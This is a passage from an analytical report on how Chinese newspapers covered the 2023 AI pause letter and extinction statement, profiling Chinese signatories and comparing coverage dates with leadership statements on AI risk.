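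Huang Tiejun's signature would be the most surprising, since the academy he directs trains large models itself. The technology journalist Knight (2023) quoted a man named Zhang, who evidently spoke for the academy, as saying that several Chinese scientists had signed the pause letter, including the academy's director. Zhang added that the academy had long concentrated on more immediate risks. He expected more work on alignment but called the issue tricky, because "smarter models can actually make things safer". This is an argument against stopping at GPT-4, so the academy is very unlikely to have adopted its director's position, if he did sign. Nobody else seems to have confirmed that he signed, and Science and Technology Daily quoted Huang on regulation later that month without mentioning a signature.

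### Five signatories in a Hong Kong newspaper

The South China Morning Post, an English-language paper in Hong Kong, found five signatories of the pause letter who were willing to talk. Cai Hengjin spoke to the paper on a Sunday. This was almost certainly 2 April, since Das (2023) rewrote the story as *Halting AI* for the Indian site Firstpost on 5 April. A reprint in Communications Today, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, names all five.

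Cai gave the most alarming reason for signing. He said some people had expected AI to take decades or even centuries to outgrow human abilities, but "we only have a couple of years". ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language, and he thought nobody could "simply pray" that a stronger system would inherit only people's good side. He wanted to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI "in the metaverse" and coach it to be good. This was an odd plan for somebody who had signed a call to pause, because it would presumably require AI development to continue.

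Zhang Yizhe was more guarded and said he did not agree with everything in the letter, though the published story doesn't include his objections. He signed to support the letter's security concerns and hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. He expected GPT-4 and larger models to raise productivity and put many people out of work.

Zhao Yaxiong, who used to work at Amazon, disliked the new habit of having ChatGPT grade research papers about chatbots. He saw it as the start of letting AI judge human work. He and Chen Yongli, whose start-up connects physical devices to the internet, both said people should not take ChatGPT's power lightly.

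Alfonso Ngan's reasons for signing were about teaching. His university was going to ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while staff agreed on a policy, and he stressed that "we're not banning this forever". The letter used the same reasoning on a larger scale, calling for a temporary pause while rules were written. But that pause would not have helped him, since his students already had ChatGPT.

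None of the five is quoted as saying that China needed time to catch up. Das still suspected this, writing that China shared an "ulterior motive" with Musk because it would struggle to build anything better than GPT-4 without the latest chips. Das offered no evidence that this had influenced any of the signatories. The theory looks weak because the Chinese executives who stood to gain most from a slower OpenAI had just publicly rejected the pause.

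The interviews are good evidence of what the five thought, but very little evidence of how the mainland press presented them. No mainland newspaper is known to have followed up the story.

### Wenhui Daily asks Zeng why he signed

Shen's interview with Zeng, published on 12 May, reached a different audience, people in Shanghai reading their local party committee's newspaper in Chinese. The headline is a question about why he signed in support of a pause. In the introduction, Shen names only one of the letter's signatories, "the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi".

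Shen then gives Zeng's credentials, starting with his place in the expert group on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Shen also lists him as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and director of a centre for AI ethics and governance. The UNESCO role makes signing a foreign petition look like a natural extension of Zeng's international work, and his post at the academy, a state body, gives him credibility at home. Shen leaves out Zeng's other centre, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, whose name might have suggested more distant worries.

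Only the first of the five questions is about the pause. Zeng is asked why he considers a six-month pause in developing large models necessary, and what he thinks of the warning Hinton gave when he left Google. The question omits the GPT-4 threshold, which Shen's introduction had stated correctly.

Zeng replies that AI companies are all working on large models, but that few people talk about how to guard against the risks. He says society is not ready for those risks but has begun experimenting too early and too aggressively. He therefore thinks a pause is necessary, so that people can deal with some of the problems and think properly about the rest.

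He also says six months would not be enough, and doubts that anyone could think through all the relevant risks in that time, let alone prevent them. He calls the period just a proposal, something to try, and says that achieving a little would be far better than making no preparations.

This answers one common objection to the letter, that nobody could make AI safe in six months. Zeng can agree with that and still want the pause. But his argument assumes that a pause would do little harm. Zhou Hongyi and the executives at Boao had objected because they thought falling behind would do great harm, and Shen does not raise this with him. Zeng also does not say what should happen after the six months. If six months is too short, the obvious next step is a longer pause, which he neither proposes nor rules out.

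Zeng's comparison with climate change is bolder. He says that dealing with AI's potential threats is no less important than dealing with the climate crisis, and may be more urgent. He doesn't say how he weighed the two. In the feature on the same page, Shen quotes Hinton making almost the same comparison, so Zeng may have been responding to the second half of the question. The comparison also puts AI among the problems that governments, including China's, already accept as shared, which makes concern about it sound respectable.

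Despite his worries about AI, Zeng repeats his view that it only appears intelligent. The reason he gives in the feature is that the models have no concept of "I". Without a self, he argues, they cannot tell themselves from others, put themselves in another person's place or understand emotion.

Zeng sees a danger in people treating a tool like AI as if it could be responsible for something. He says AI may assist human decisions but can't replace them, because it is not alive and nobody can hold it to account. Many industries are trying to use it as a replacement anyway, and Zhao's complaint about ChatGPT grading papers is a small example. Zeng also worries that fabricated information makes it hard for people to believe what they see and hear.

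Those are serious reasons for caution, but the letter's own reasons better support his call for a pause. The signatories wanted to stop at GPT-4 because larger models might have unpredictable abilities. If the main problem is that people trust existing models too much, pausing work on larger ones would not stop them.

Shen asks whether humans can permanently keep control of AI so that it remains a tool. Zeng answers that "we have no choice", then turns to ethical frameworks, testing, legislation and technology that puts the rules into practice. He never says whether he believes permanent control is possible.

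By then the interview has moved far from the pause. Zeng says that people should do more creative and caring work, such as looking after children and the elderly, which would be hardest for AI to take over, and that cities should keep spaces where nobody needs to use AI. He tells anxious parents that children with spare time would do better to study some psychology and philosophy than to start on AI early.

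Shen treats Zeng as an authority throughout and never challenges him, even though the feature beside the interview includes Hinton's remark that stopping AI is a naive idea. Shen also asks Zeng for advice on bringing up children, which reporters do not usually ask of someone they consider a troublemaker. The editor's note on the page calls the question of where humanity goes next a compulsory exam question (必答题), and Zeng uses the same phrase about governing AI. The phrase is common, so this may be a coincidence, but the editor may well have taken it from him. In the feature, Shen relies on Zeng to explain whether language models are intelligent and doesn't mention that Zeng had signed anything.

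This respectful treatment also made his signature less awkward. Most of what he recommended, such as rules, testing and legislation, matched what the government was already doing. The pause was the exception, but Shen did not ask whether Baidu or Alibaba should stop training models. Zeng's criticism of companies that rush ahead applies to Chinese firms as much as to American ones, but he names none. The interview shows that a scientist could defend the pause in a party newspaper, as long as the interviewer did not ask what it would mean for China. Zeng took a softer line three weeks later in his English essay for Global Times, writing that the people behind the two documents did not want to hold AI back.

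### Zhang Ya-Qin's quieter signature

Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, publicised his signature. Its English account of his June discussion with Max Tegmark and David Krueger said that all three had "recently co-signed" the extinction statement. It described the statement as a reminder not to overlook potential risks while concentrating on technological progress. This was a very mild summary of a sentence about human extinction, and it omitted both the word "extinction" and the comparison with pandemics.

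The discussion itself was less mild. The institute reported that the three men saw a danger of AI running out of control because nobody fully understands how it works. They said that unpredictable behaviour may be tolerable in a chatbot but would be catastrophic in a system that controls nuclear weapons. They also complained that profit-seeking companies, often rather than policymakers, control how AI develops. Krueger wanted to slow the "AI arms race". Zhang offered the principles that AI should be "Responsive, Resilient, and Responsible", and said that ethics and values should come before technology.

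The institute's account does not mention the pause letter, which Tegmark's organisation had published eleven weeks earlier, or that he had led the campaign for a pause. It describes him as the founder of the Future of Life Institute and the author of a book, *Life 3.0*. The account adds that his proposal to use AI to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe "does not mean that we need to stop AI research". The letter's signatories had given the same reassurance.

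One search found no Chinese version, but there probably was one. The institute also posted a second English account, Tsinghua AIR's *The Future Is Here* (2023), which names the lecture series differently and calls Zhang "Dean" where the first uses "President". Two people translating the same Chinese text could easily produce such differences.

Nineteen days after the discussion, Zhang spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, in a session on whether generative AI was a friend or a foe. The Chinese report from his institute, Tsinghua AIR, *AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023) ("In the AI era, give entrepreneurs, researchers and companies more confidence"), leads with optimism. Zhang called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He welcomed the nearly one hundred generative AI companies that had appeared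 in China in about six months, and said a fully competitive market was a good one. These views are compatible with a fear of extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with Krueger's wish to slow the race.

In March 2025 the Chinese edition of Global Times ran a long interview with Zhang at the Boao Forum, *10年后,机器人数量或将超过人类* ("In ten years, robots may outnumber humans") (Chen, 2025). It introduces him as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and one of the forum's AI stars. Most of the interview is about how people will live. Zhang expects them to work two or three days a week within ten years and, a few decades from now, to own perhaps ten robots each, some of them virtual. He thinks China could lead this industrial revolution after following or watching the first three.

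Chen does not mention the extinction statement. Zhang says something similar to it, that from now on people should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons. But when Chen asks about the greatest risk, Zhang names "AI isolation", meaning that countries split AI into separate systems for geopolitical reasons. He thinks people can overcome the technical risks. Chen's subheading is about isolation rather than the nuclear comparison.

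A Chinese official could have given the same answer about isolation. The newspaper did not necessarily hide the signature, since the statement was nearly two years old and Chen had come to ask about robots. A search in Chinese found no article from 2023 about Zhang signing, but that is also weak evidence. Even less is known in the case of Zhan Xianyuan, the most junior of the Tsinghua signatories.

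### Foreign signatories as friends of Tsinghua

Another Tsinghua institute went further than Zhang's by putting the pause in a headline. In May 2023 the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) posted a short item in English, *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused*. It introduced Russell, one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, as a member of the institute's academic committee. It also quoted his account of being told "We haven't the faintest idea" when he asked Microsoft whether its AI system had goals of its own.

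The item is only a few lines long and doesn't amount to a policy, and the institute may simply have reused the title of one of Russell's interviews. Liang Zheng, the institute's deputy head, told Wenhui Daily the same month that people need not worry too much. But the institute was clearly happy to be seen with Russell while he was calling for a pause.

In June, the English edition of Global Times presented Tegmark differently, showing foreign readers a distinguished visitor who praised China. Under a subheading that referred to China's "unique role", it quoted him as telling the Beijing Academy's conference that no country could tackle AI alone and that China was "uniquely positioned" in the field.

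### What happened to them afterwards

Zeng's standing rose after he signed. In July 2023, two months after his interview with Shen, he addressed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Wikipedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. He also joined the UN's advisory body on AI, and Time magazine named him one of the hundred most influential people in the field.

Official bodies in China trusted him too. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site, describes him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of a Beijing laboratory for safe AI. He also sat on the board of a national committee on AI governance. The profile gives no dates for these positions. He may have joined the committee before he signed either document, and if so, he did not lose his seat for signing. A Beijing Normal University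 laboratory reported in Chinese that he helped launch an international research network at a Belt and Road science conference in 2025. His partner at the ceremony, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, had also signed both documents.

Zhang Ya-Qin became a regular organiser of joint warnings. In October 2023 he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. Zhang and Zeng signed the resulting statement, which said that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The signatories called on governments to register the most capable models and shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines, and on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

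All of this was far more specific than the single sentence Zhang had signed in May, and this time Tsinghua AIR published the full text in Chinese, with his name near the top. The translator used 生存性风险, "risk to survival", which is harder to misread than the term Zeng had used in Wenhui Daily. Five months after the extinction statement, the institute was willing to tell Chinese readers that its dean thought AI might threaten humanity's existence.

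Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that Zhang, speaking for himself in late November, called for 10 per cent of capital to go to safety. That seems much less than the third he had signed up to a month earlier, though he may have been measuring something different. The article lists several Chinese signatures on international AI documents, but not those on the extinction statement.

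At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists agreed that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity, as Tsinghua AIR (2024) reported in Chinese. The fifth took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covered it in English, and Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") printed the whole declaration in Chinese.

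The London signatories concentrated on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. They expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. The text mentions loss of control only as one of the dangers that will follow. Governments find it easier to agree on countering terrorists than on restraining their own companies, which may be why the text is so easy to publicise. But it does call for laws that require tests before release and delays where the tests justify them. This loosely resembles the pause, although it would hold back a model's release rather than its training.

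On 30 April 2026 Zeng spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the other speakers were Tegmark, Krueger and Xue Lan, the head of Tsinghua's governance institute. Three of the four speakers had signed both documents in 2023. The speakers argued that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that current assessments might underestimate the risk, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Pekingnology noted that the White House and the Chinese government were then considering putting AI on the agenda for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. A state researcher would be unlikely to take part in such a meeting at that time if the authorities held his signatures against him.

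None of this proves that the signatories faced no repercussions. Pressure on a scientist can be private, and nobody seems to have looked systematically for domestic criticism of them. Fu Jie, an AI safety researcher in Hong Kong, described a more ordinary problem to Sixth Tone. He spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding, and said people needed to know that such work "won't hold their careers back".

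Zeng and Zhang were also well protected by their standing, as Zeng already advised UNESCO and Zhang belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The lesser-known signatories, such as Cai in Wuhan and Zhang Yizhe in Nanjing, would be a better test of how risky it was to sign, but no account of how they fared afterwards has been found.

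## Whether the coverage came before or after leadership statements

State newspapers published two English opinion pieces supporting the pause letter before the Politburo mentioned artificial general intelligence at its meeting on 28 April 2023. Wenhui Daily's page, the first known Chinese-language coverage in a party newspaper, came two weeks after that meeting. All the known Chinese reports on the extinction statement appeared after the Central National Security Commission met on 30 May.

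The dates are too thin as evidence to show that editors wrote freely for foreigners but waited for the leaders before writing for readers at home. The comparison rests on four newspaper items, only one of them in Chinese. Xi Jinping had also spoken about the risks of AI in 2018, and neither readout from the spring of 2023 mentions loss of control.

### The official record

On 31 October 2018 Xi gave a speech at a Politburo study session on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) contains an English version of Xinhua's report on the session. Xi told officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI" and to make sure AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted laws and ethical principles to ensure its "healthy development".

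Study sessions are partly a way to send signals to lower officials, and sessions on AI are rare. After the 2018 session, the next one on AI was in April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). But risk took up very little of Xi's 2018 speech. He mostly discussed how China could lead in AI, which he called a "strategic handhold" in global competition. The sentence on risk comes near the end, shortly after he recommends AI for smart cities and public security.

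The word "controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous. Chinese officials often use it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and in the same speech Xi called for core AI technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". The sentence on risk was about the public's interests and national security, so there he probably meant that people should be able to manage what AI does, though he did not say that AI might escape anyone's control.

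In 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. They include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", quoted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). The ministry's newspaper published Gong's column about an out-of-control AI race after the committee had issued these norms.

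The CAC's draft rules of 11 April 2023 addressed what chatbots might write and had little to do with systems becoming too powerful to stop. Singer and colleagues say the security evaluations in the regulation mainly served to prevent politically sensitive content.

Seventeen days later the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Xinhua's English readout, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), has one sentence on AI, just after it mentions charging points and power grids for electric vehicles. The sentence begins "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", and calls for "an enabling environment for innovation" and "remaining on high alert against risks".

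The English wording conveys more alarm than the original Chinese phrase, 重视防范风险. A translation by Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* renders it more closely as "importance should be attached to risk prevention". The Politburo used the same verb, 重视, for developing general AI and for preventing risks, and the verb does not suggest a high alert.

The Politburo did not name the risks either. Elsewhere in the readout, the leaders wanted to "prevent and defuse" risks at small banks and in other key areas, so the warning about AI may be little more than a standard precaution. Because the meeting was about the economy, the warning could even have covered the bubble in technology shares that Economic Daily had written about earlier that month.

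Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission on the afternoon of 30 May. Xinhua's Chinese readout lists five areas of work, one of which covers networks, data and AI: 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平. AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) quotes Xinhua's English version of this phrase, "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence".

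安全 means both "security" and "safety", so how relevant this phrase seems to the extinction statement depends on the translation. Heide translates it as a call for "a raised level of AI safety governance", which sounds much closer to the statement. The surrounding text favours "security", because the preceding item is political security and the rest of the list covers early warning of national security risks, national security law and national security education. The commission did call for "extreme" thinking (极限思维) and readiness for dangerous storms, but it was discussing national security as a whole.

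Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. In it, China set out in general terms how it thinks countries should govern AI, and asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. No earlier leadership statement is known to have called for human control so directly, although the ministry's committee had used almost the same words two years before.

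### The intervals

The table compares the dates of the four newspaper items and two commercial translations with those of the official statements of 2023. All six were published more than four years after Xi's 2018 speech.

| Article | CAC draft, 11 April | Politburo, 28 April | Security commission, 30 May | Global initiative, 18 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuangtoutiao translation, 30 March (Chinese) | 12 days before | 29 days before | 61 days before | 202 days before |
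| China Daily opinion item, 3 April (English) | 8 days before | 25 days before | 57 days before | 198 days before |
| Science and Technology Daily column, 13 April (English) | 2 days after | 15 days before | 47 days before | 188 days before |
| Wenhui Daily page, 12 May (Chinese) | 31 days after | 14 days after | 18 days before | 159 days before |
| Fortune China translation, 3 June (Chinese) | 53 days after | 36 days after | 4 days after | 137 days before |
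| Global Times essay, 4 June (English) | 54 days after | 37 days after | 5 days after | 136 days before |

The table omits the article in the Chinese edition of Global Times, because its exact date is unknown.

Coverage that closely followed an official statement did not necessarily refer to it. The shortest interval in the table is the two days between the CAC's draft and Gong's column, which does not mention the draft. Shen's feature in Wenhui Daily, published a month after the draft, discusses it in some detail. The feature does not cite the Politburo readout, which was only two weeks old and would have been more prestigious to quote.

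Zeng's essay in Global Times does not cite the security commission. The editors knew about the meeting, because Global Times' *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), a staff report, had appeared on the newspaper's English site at 12:53 a.m. on 31 May. They may have had "governance" in mind when they gave Zeng's essay a headline about regulation. But many people, including Sam Altman, were calling for AI regulation that week, so the headline can be explained without the commission.

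Fortune China's translation of Bove's article is even less likely to have been a response to the meeting, because four days is a normal delay for a translated magazine article.

### What counts as a signal

If any official talk of AI safety counts as a signal from the leadership, all the coverage came afterwards. Xi's 2018 speech had already made the subject respectable, and by March 2023 editors had a politically safe phrase for AI risk.

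People were still using that language in 2023. At the Boao Forum on 30 March, Du Lan of iFlytek wanted AI that was "safe, controllable and benefits human beings", which is close to Xi's formula. The title of Zeng's June essay included "Healthy Development of AI", a phrase from the headline of Xinhua's 2018 report. But "healthy development" is common in official Chinese, so Zeng may not have had Xi's speech in mind. In April, for example, the Politburo had called for the "steady and healthy development" of the property market.

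A quotation in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023), a longer version of the AP story, is better evidence. According to that article, Beijing Youth Daily reported on 30 May that the party meeting had reinforced the need to assess potential risks, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure AI's "safety, reliability, and ability to control". None of this is in the commission's readout, but it matches Xi's 2018 sentence almost clause by clause. The newspaper had probably added the 2018 remark as background, and AP's reporter mistook it for part of the new statement. If so, a Beijing newspaper was still using Xi's 2018 wording to explain the leaders' views on AI risk.

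This definition is too broad to explain much. A signal that had been in force for more than four years can help explain why editors felt able to discuss AI risk at all, but not why they did so in a particular week.

If only a leadership statement about general AI counts, some of the coverage came before it and some after. Heide found that the Politburo's 28 April readout was its first to promote general AI. By then, China Daily and Science and Technology Daily had published their opinion pieces, and technology sites had translated the letter. The Wenhui Daily page and all known coverage of the extinction statement came later.

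The Politburo's term, 通用人工智能, can mean either human-level artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary large chatbot. Economic Daily, in an article quoting the Politburo, defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That sounds more ambitious than a chatbot, but the definition doesn't include surpassing humans.

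Beijing's city government took the Politburo's sentence mainly as encouragement to develop AI. In the weeks after the meeting it issued two plans. According to Heide's summary, three of their four priorities are more computing power, more training data and better algorithms. The fourth is safety and oversight, which includes independent testing and research on "intent alignment". The pause letter's signatories had also wanted AI that was "aligned", but the city's officials could easily have taken the idea from the many researchers in Beijing who wanted the same thing.

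A strong supporter of the pause could therefore have found the Politburo's sentence discouraging. A month after the letter became news, China's leaders had publicly decided to develop general AI. If Wenhui Daily's editors saw the readout as permission to discuss the dangers, they were relying on its last few words.

If only statements about loss of control count as leadership signals, all the coverage of both documents came before the first signal. The leadership did not call for AI to stay under human control until the October 2023 initiative, more than six months after China Daily called for a "suspension button" and four and a half months after Zeng's essay. The coverage came later if "controllable" in Xi's 2018 speech counts as a signal, or if the 2021 norms do, although those came from a ministry's expert committee rather than the leadership.

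This narrow definition is the most useful one for judging the two documents, because their warnings about loss of control and extinction made them unusual. Officials had long been willing to talk about AI being unsafe. Newspapers printed the documents' more alarming warnings months before Xi endorsed anything similar, so at least on this subject they did not need a leader to speak first. They may still have had private guidance, which would not appear in a list of public statements.

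### Two announcements on 30 May

The extinction statement and the security commission's readout appeared on the same day, and some reports connected them. AP's shorter story put the two side by side, but the version in The Christian Science Monitor said the Chinese statement "also followed" the scientists' warning. A reader could take this to mean that Xi was responding to the warning.

Xinhua's short report *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security* (2023) is timestamped 20:32 Beijing time on the website of China Daily's Hong Kong edition. The Chinese readout may have come out earlier. *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's foreign service, followed at 21:58.

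It is harder to establish what time the Center for AI Safety published its statement, because its press release has a date but no time. CNN's report, *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (Fung, 2023), first appeared at 9:33 a.m. US Eastern time, which was 21:33 in Beijing, an hour after Xinhua's short report. The statement was public by then, but it could have been public for several hours already.

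The New York Times had its article ready before the statement was released. A post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, preserves an early version of the article in which industry leaders are "planning to warn on Tuesday" and the statement is "expected to be released". The post doesn't show a time. If the statement was released at five in the morning in New York, to catch the day's news, it would have been five in the afternoon in Beijing, when the commission may still have been meeting.

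The order of publication is therefore unknown, and AP's "followed" is a guess unless the agency had information it didn't print. But the order hardly matters, because neither text could have been a reaction to the other. The Center for AI Safety had collected and checked more than 350 signatures before it published anything. The commission approved two policy documents that afternoon, and its staff can hardly have drafted those, or the accompanying list of priorities, in a few hours.

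The Chinese signatories knew about the extinction statement before the public did, and one of them could have mentioned it to an official. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the commission's mention of AI, about five words long, does not look like a response to a warning about extinction.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety timed the statement to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI regulation. DW does not give a source for this. If it is right, the organisers had US and EU politicians in mind, and the timing of the meeting in Beijing was a coincidence.

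Western agencies also exaggerated the Chinese signal. AP's headline was about China warning of AI risks, while the headlines on the reports by Global Times, CGTN and Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) were about modernising the national security system. Xinhua's short report didn't mention AI. A newspaper editor in China who read only the Chinese headlines on 31 May would not have learned that the commission had discussed AI.

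### Why the order is weak evidence of cause

The foreign organisations' publication dates largely determined the order in the table. The pause letter came out a month before the Politburo met, so any newspaper that covered it promptly falls "before" the readout. The extinction statement came out on the day of the commission's meeting, so any coverage falls "after". The same pattern would have appeared even if editors had ignored both meetings.

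Wenhui Daily's page is the only case that doesn't fit this explanation, because Shen wrote about the letter six weeks late. But Hinton's departure from Google prompted the page, and if he had left in mid-April, it would probably have come out before the Politburo met.

Party newspapers often repeat leaders' phrases, so the absence of the Politburo's sentence from Shen's page is slight evidence against a connection. An editor might still have read the meeting's official summary, felt reassured that risk was an acceptable subject, and seen no need to mention an economic meeting in a feature about chatbots.

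China Daily's item of 3 April came before every official statement of 2023 in the table, but the propaganda authorities may already have known what was coming. The CAC published its draft only eight days later and must have been working on it for some time. Somebody may have told editors that articles about AI risk were welcome, but there is no evidence of this, and China Daily's mixed coverage that week makes it less likely.

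The comparison also rests on very few items. Only four exactly dated pieces in state or party newspapers discuss one of the documents at length, as opinion or features, and three of them are in English. The only evidence that coverage in domestic party newspapers came after the Politburo's statement is a single page in a Shanghai paper. One Chinese-language article from People's Daily or Xinhua in early April would reverse that conclusion, as would the original of China Daily's item, if that first ran in The Beijing News.

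A proper test would need to count hundreds of Chinese articles on AI risk from the weeks before and after 28 April and 30 May, and check whether the leaders' phrases spread through them afterwards. If coverage rose only when a foreign warning appeared, the meetings probably made little difference. A rise after the meetings across many newspapers, in similar words, would be good evidence that editors were following the leaders.

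### Did the scientists influence the leaders?

The scientists may in turn have influenced the leaders. Singer and colleagues write in their summary that the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in international forums and publications "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one second to economic growth. Their two examples are the extinction statement and the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

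The mechanism in the researchers' account is plausible because Chinese academics often supply officials with policy ideas and sometimes advise senior leaders. A professor who signs a foreign document may therefore be able to explain it to influential people. The researchers drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents, which offer far more evidence than a few newspaper pages.

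The extinction statement came out 141 days before Xi announced the global initiative and nearly fourteen months before the Third Plenum of July 2024, a major meeting of the party's Central Committee. The plenum's decision set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which Singer and colleagues call the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then.

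But the paper gives no example of an official who changed their mind because of the extinction statement. The main text makes a weaker claim than the summary, which is that the statement and a later one from Oxford "signaled Chinese experts' growing recognition" of AI safety as an international concern. This weaker claim is about the experts' views, and it would be true even if no leader had read either statement.

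The statement's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Bletchley summit. China sent an official delegation to the summit and signed its declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. A government's signature seems much more likely to make a subject legitimate for its officials than the signatures of a few professors. Singer and colleagues profile four people as builders of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, but they mention a signature on the extinction statement only for Zeng Yi. For Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, they cite later joint statements with Western scientists.

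The extinction statement cannot have started official interest in AI safety, because Xi's speech, the 2021 norms, the CAC's draft and the Politburo's readout all came before it. At most it drew attention to a more extreme kind of risk. The plenum's decision is poor evidence even of that, because it did not specify which risks the new system should address, and the official explanation of it referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The decision listed the system among responses to public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The extinction statement also compared AI risk to pandemics, but after COVID-19 any Chinese list of public safety problems would have included them.

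The CAC published its final rules on generative AI in July 2023, within months of the two documents. The rules were less restrictive than the April draft and gave equal emphasis to development and security. Singer and colleagues attribute this to the party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The signatories might have hoped for tighter rules, but the scientists' warning of extinction evidently did not persuade the regulator.

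"Legitimized" may more modestly mean that the signatures made it easier for other Chinese experts and officials to raise the subject. This reading is easier to believe. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, kept their positions and went on to sign stronger statements, and colleagues who were unsure whether such talk was safe could see that. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the new safety body mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. If so, the statement and the summit may have shown officials that other countries were holding these discussions without China, whether or not anyone in the leadership worried about extinction.

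The influence could equally have begun with the leaders. Xue worked on human control in an official role, as chair of the committee behind the 2021 norms, before he signed international warnings. Xi's 2018 wording and the ministry's norms may have made it easier for experts like him to sign a foreign document about AI risk.

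## Explanations for the coverage

Four explanations each account for part of the 2023 coverage. They can all be true, but they lead to different expectations about what Chinese editors would print.

| Explanation | What the coverage should look like |
|---|---|
| Editors relayed a big foreign story | It follows Western news reports and centres on famous names |
| Official language had already made safe AI an acceptable subject | It turns to regulation and does not criticise Chinese policy |
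| A pause would have held back American labs first | State newspapers favour it and Chinese companies don't mind it |
| The articles were meant for foreigners | Support is stronger in English than in Chinese |

Two later petitions, from October 2025 and July 2026, help distinguish between these explanations. By the time they appeared, China's leaders had spoken more plainly about AI risk and Chinese models were much stronger.

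### A big foreign story

Most of the coverage in the first few days can be explained without politics. Chinese headline writers put Musk first, as Time had, and ChainCatcher and Fortune China took their reports on the extinction statement from American publications. Even Wenhui Daily's late feature was prompted by an event abroad, Hinton's departure from Google.

Chinese outlets picked up later Western essays in much the same way. AI Frontiers found two waves of Chinese articles about "Situational Awareness", an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The second wave came about a year after publication, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund attracted attention. "Superintelligence Strategy" prompted only six Chinese articles, even though its authors include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, while two of the other essays had more than twenty each.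 Its subject, deterrence between the United States and China, was probably more sensitive, and duller for readers who wanted technology news.

China Daily's opinion writer and Gong, the Science and Technology Daily columnist, both endorsed the pause letter or its spirit. This is hard to explain if editors were only passing on foreign news, because they would have had no reason to take sides.

### Official language on safe AI

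Editors could use Xi's 2018 phrase, "secure, reliable, and controllable", to present a foreign warning as support for what the party already wanted. Gong ended with a call for laws, and Shen's feature in Wenhui Daily covered the CAC's draft rules at length. Global Times ran Zeng's essay under a headline about regulation. In the known articles, no writer criticises a Chinese rule or asks whether Baidu should stop training models.

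Editors can stay within such limits without orders. In one example from AI Frontiers, a Chinese headhunting firm translated an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and replaced the Communist Party with "large state entities". Propaganda officials are unlikely to have instructed the firm to do this. Other Chinese writers discussed Amodei's references to China directly, which also suggests that individuals were making their own choices.

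This explanation is a little too easy to confirm. Chinese newspapers rarely criticise central policy, so the lack of criticism here is weak evidence. Calls for regulation were also common that spring, abroad and among Zeng's survey respondents, so a columnist could have reached the same conclusion without thinking of Xi.

Official language also doesn't explain China Daily's opinion item well, because its writer asked for a pause, not laws. It can explain why AI risk was a safe topic, but by April 2023 no leader had said anything that would have made it safe to recommend a pause.

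### A pause for the Americans

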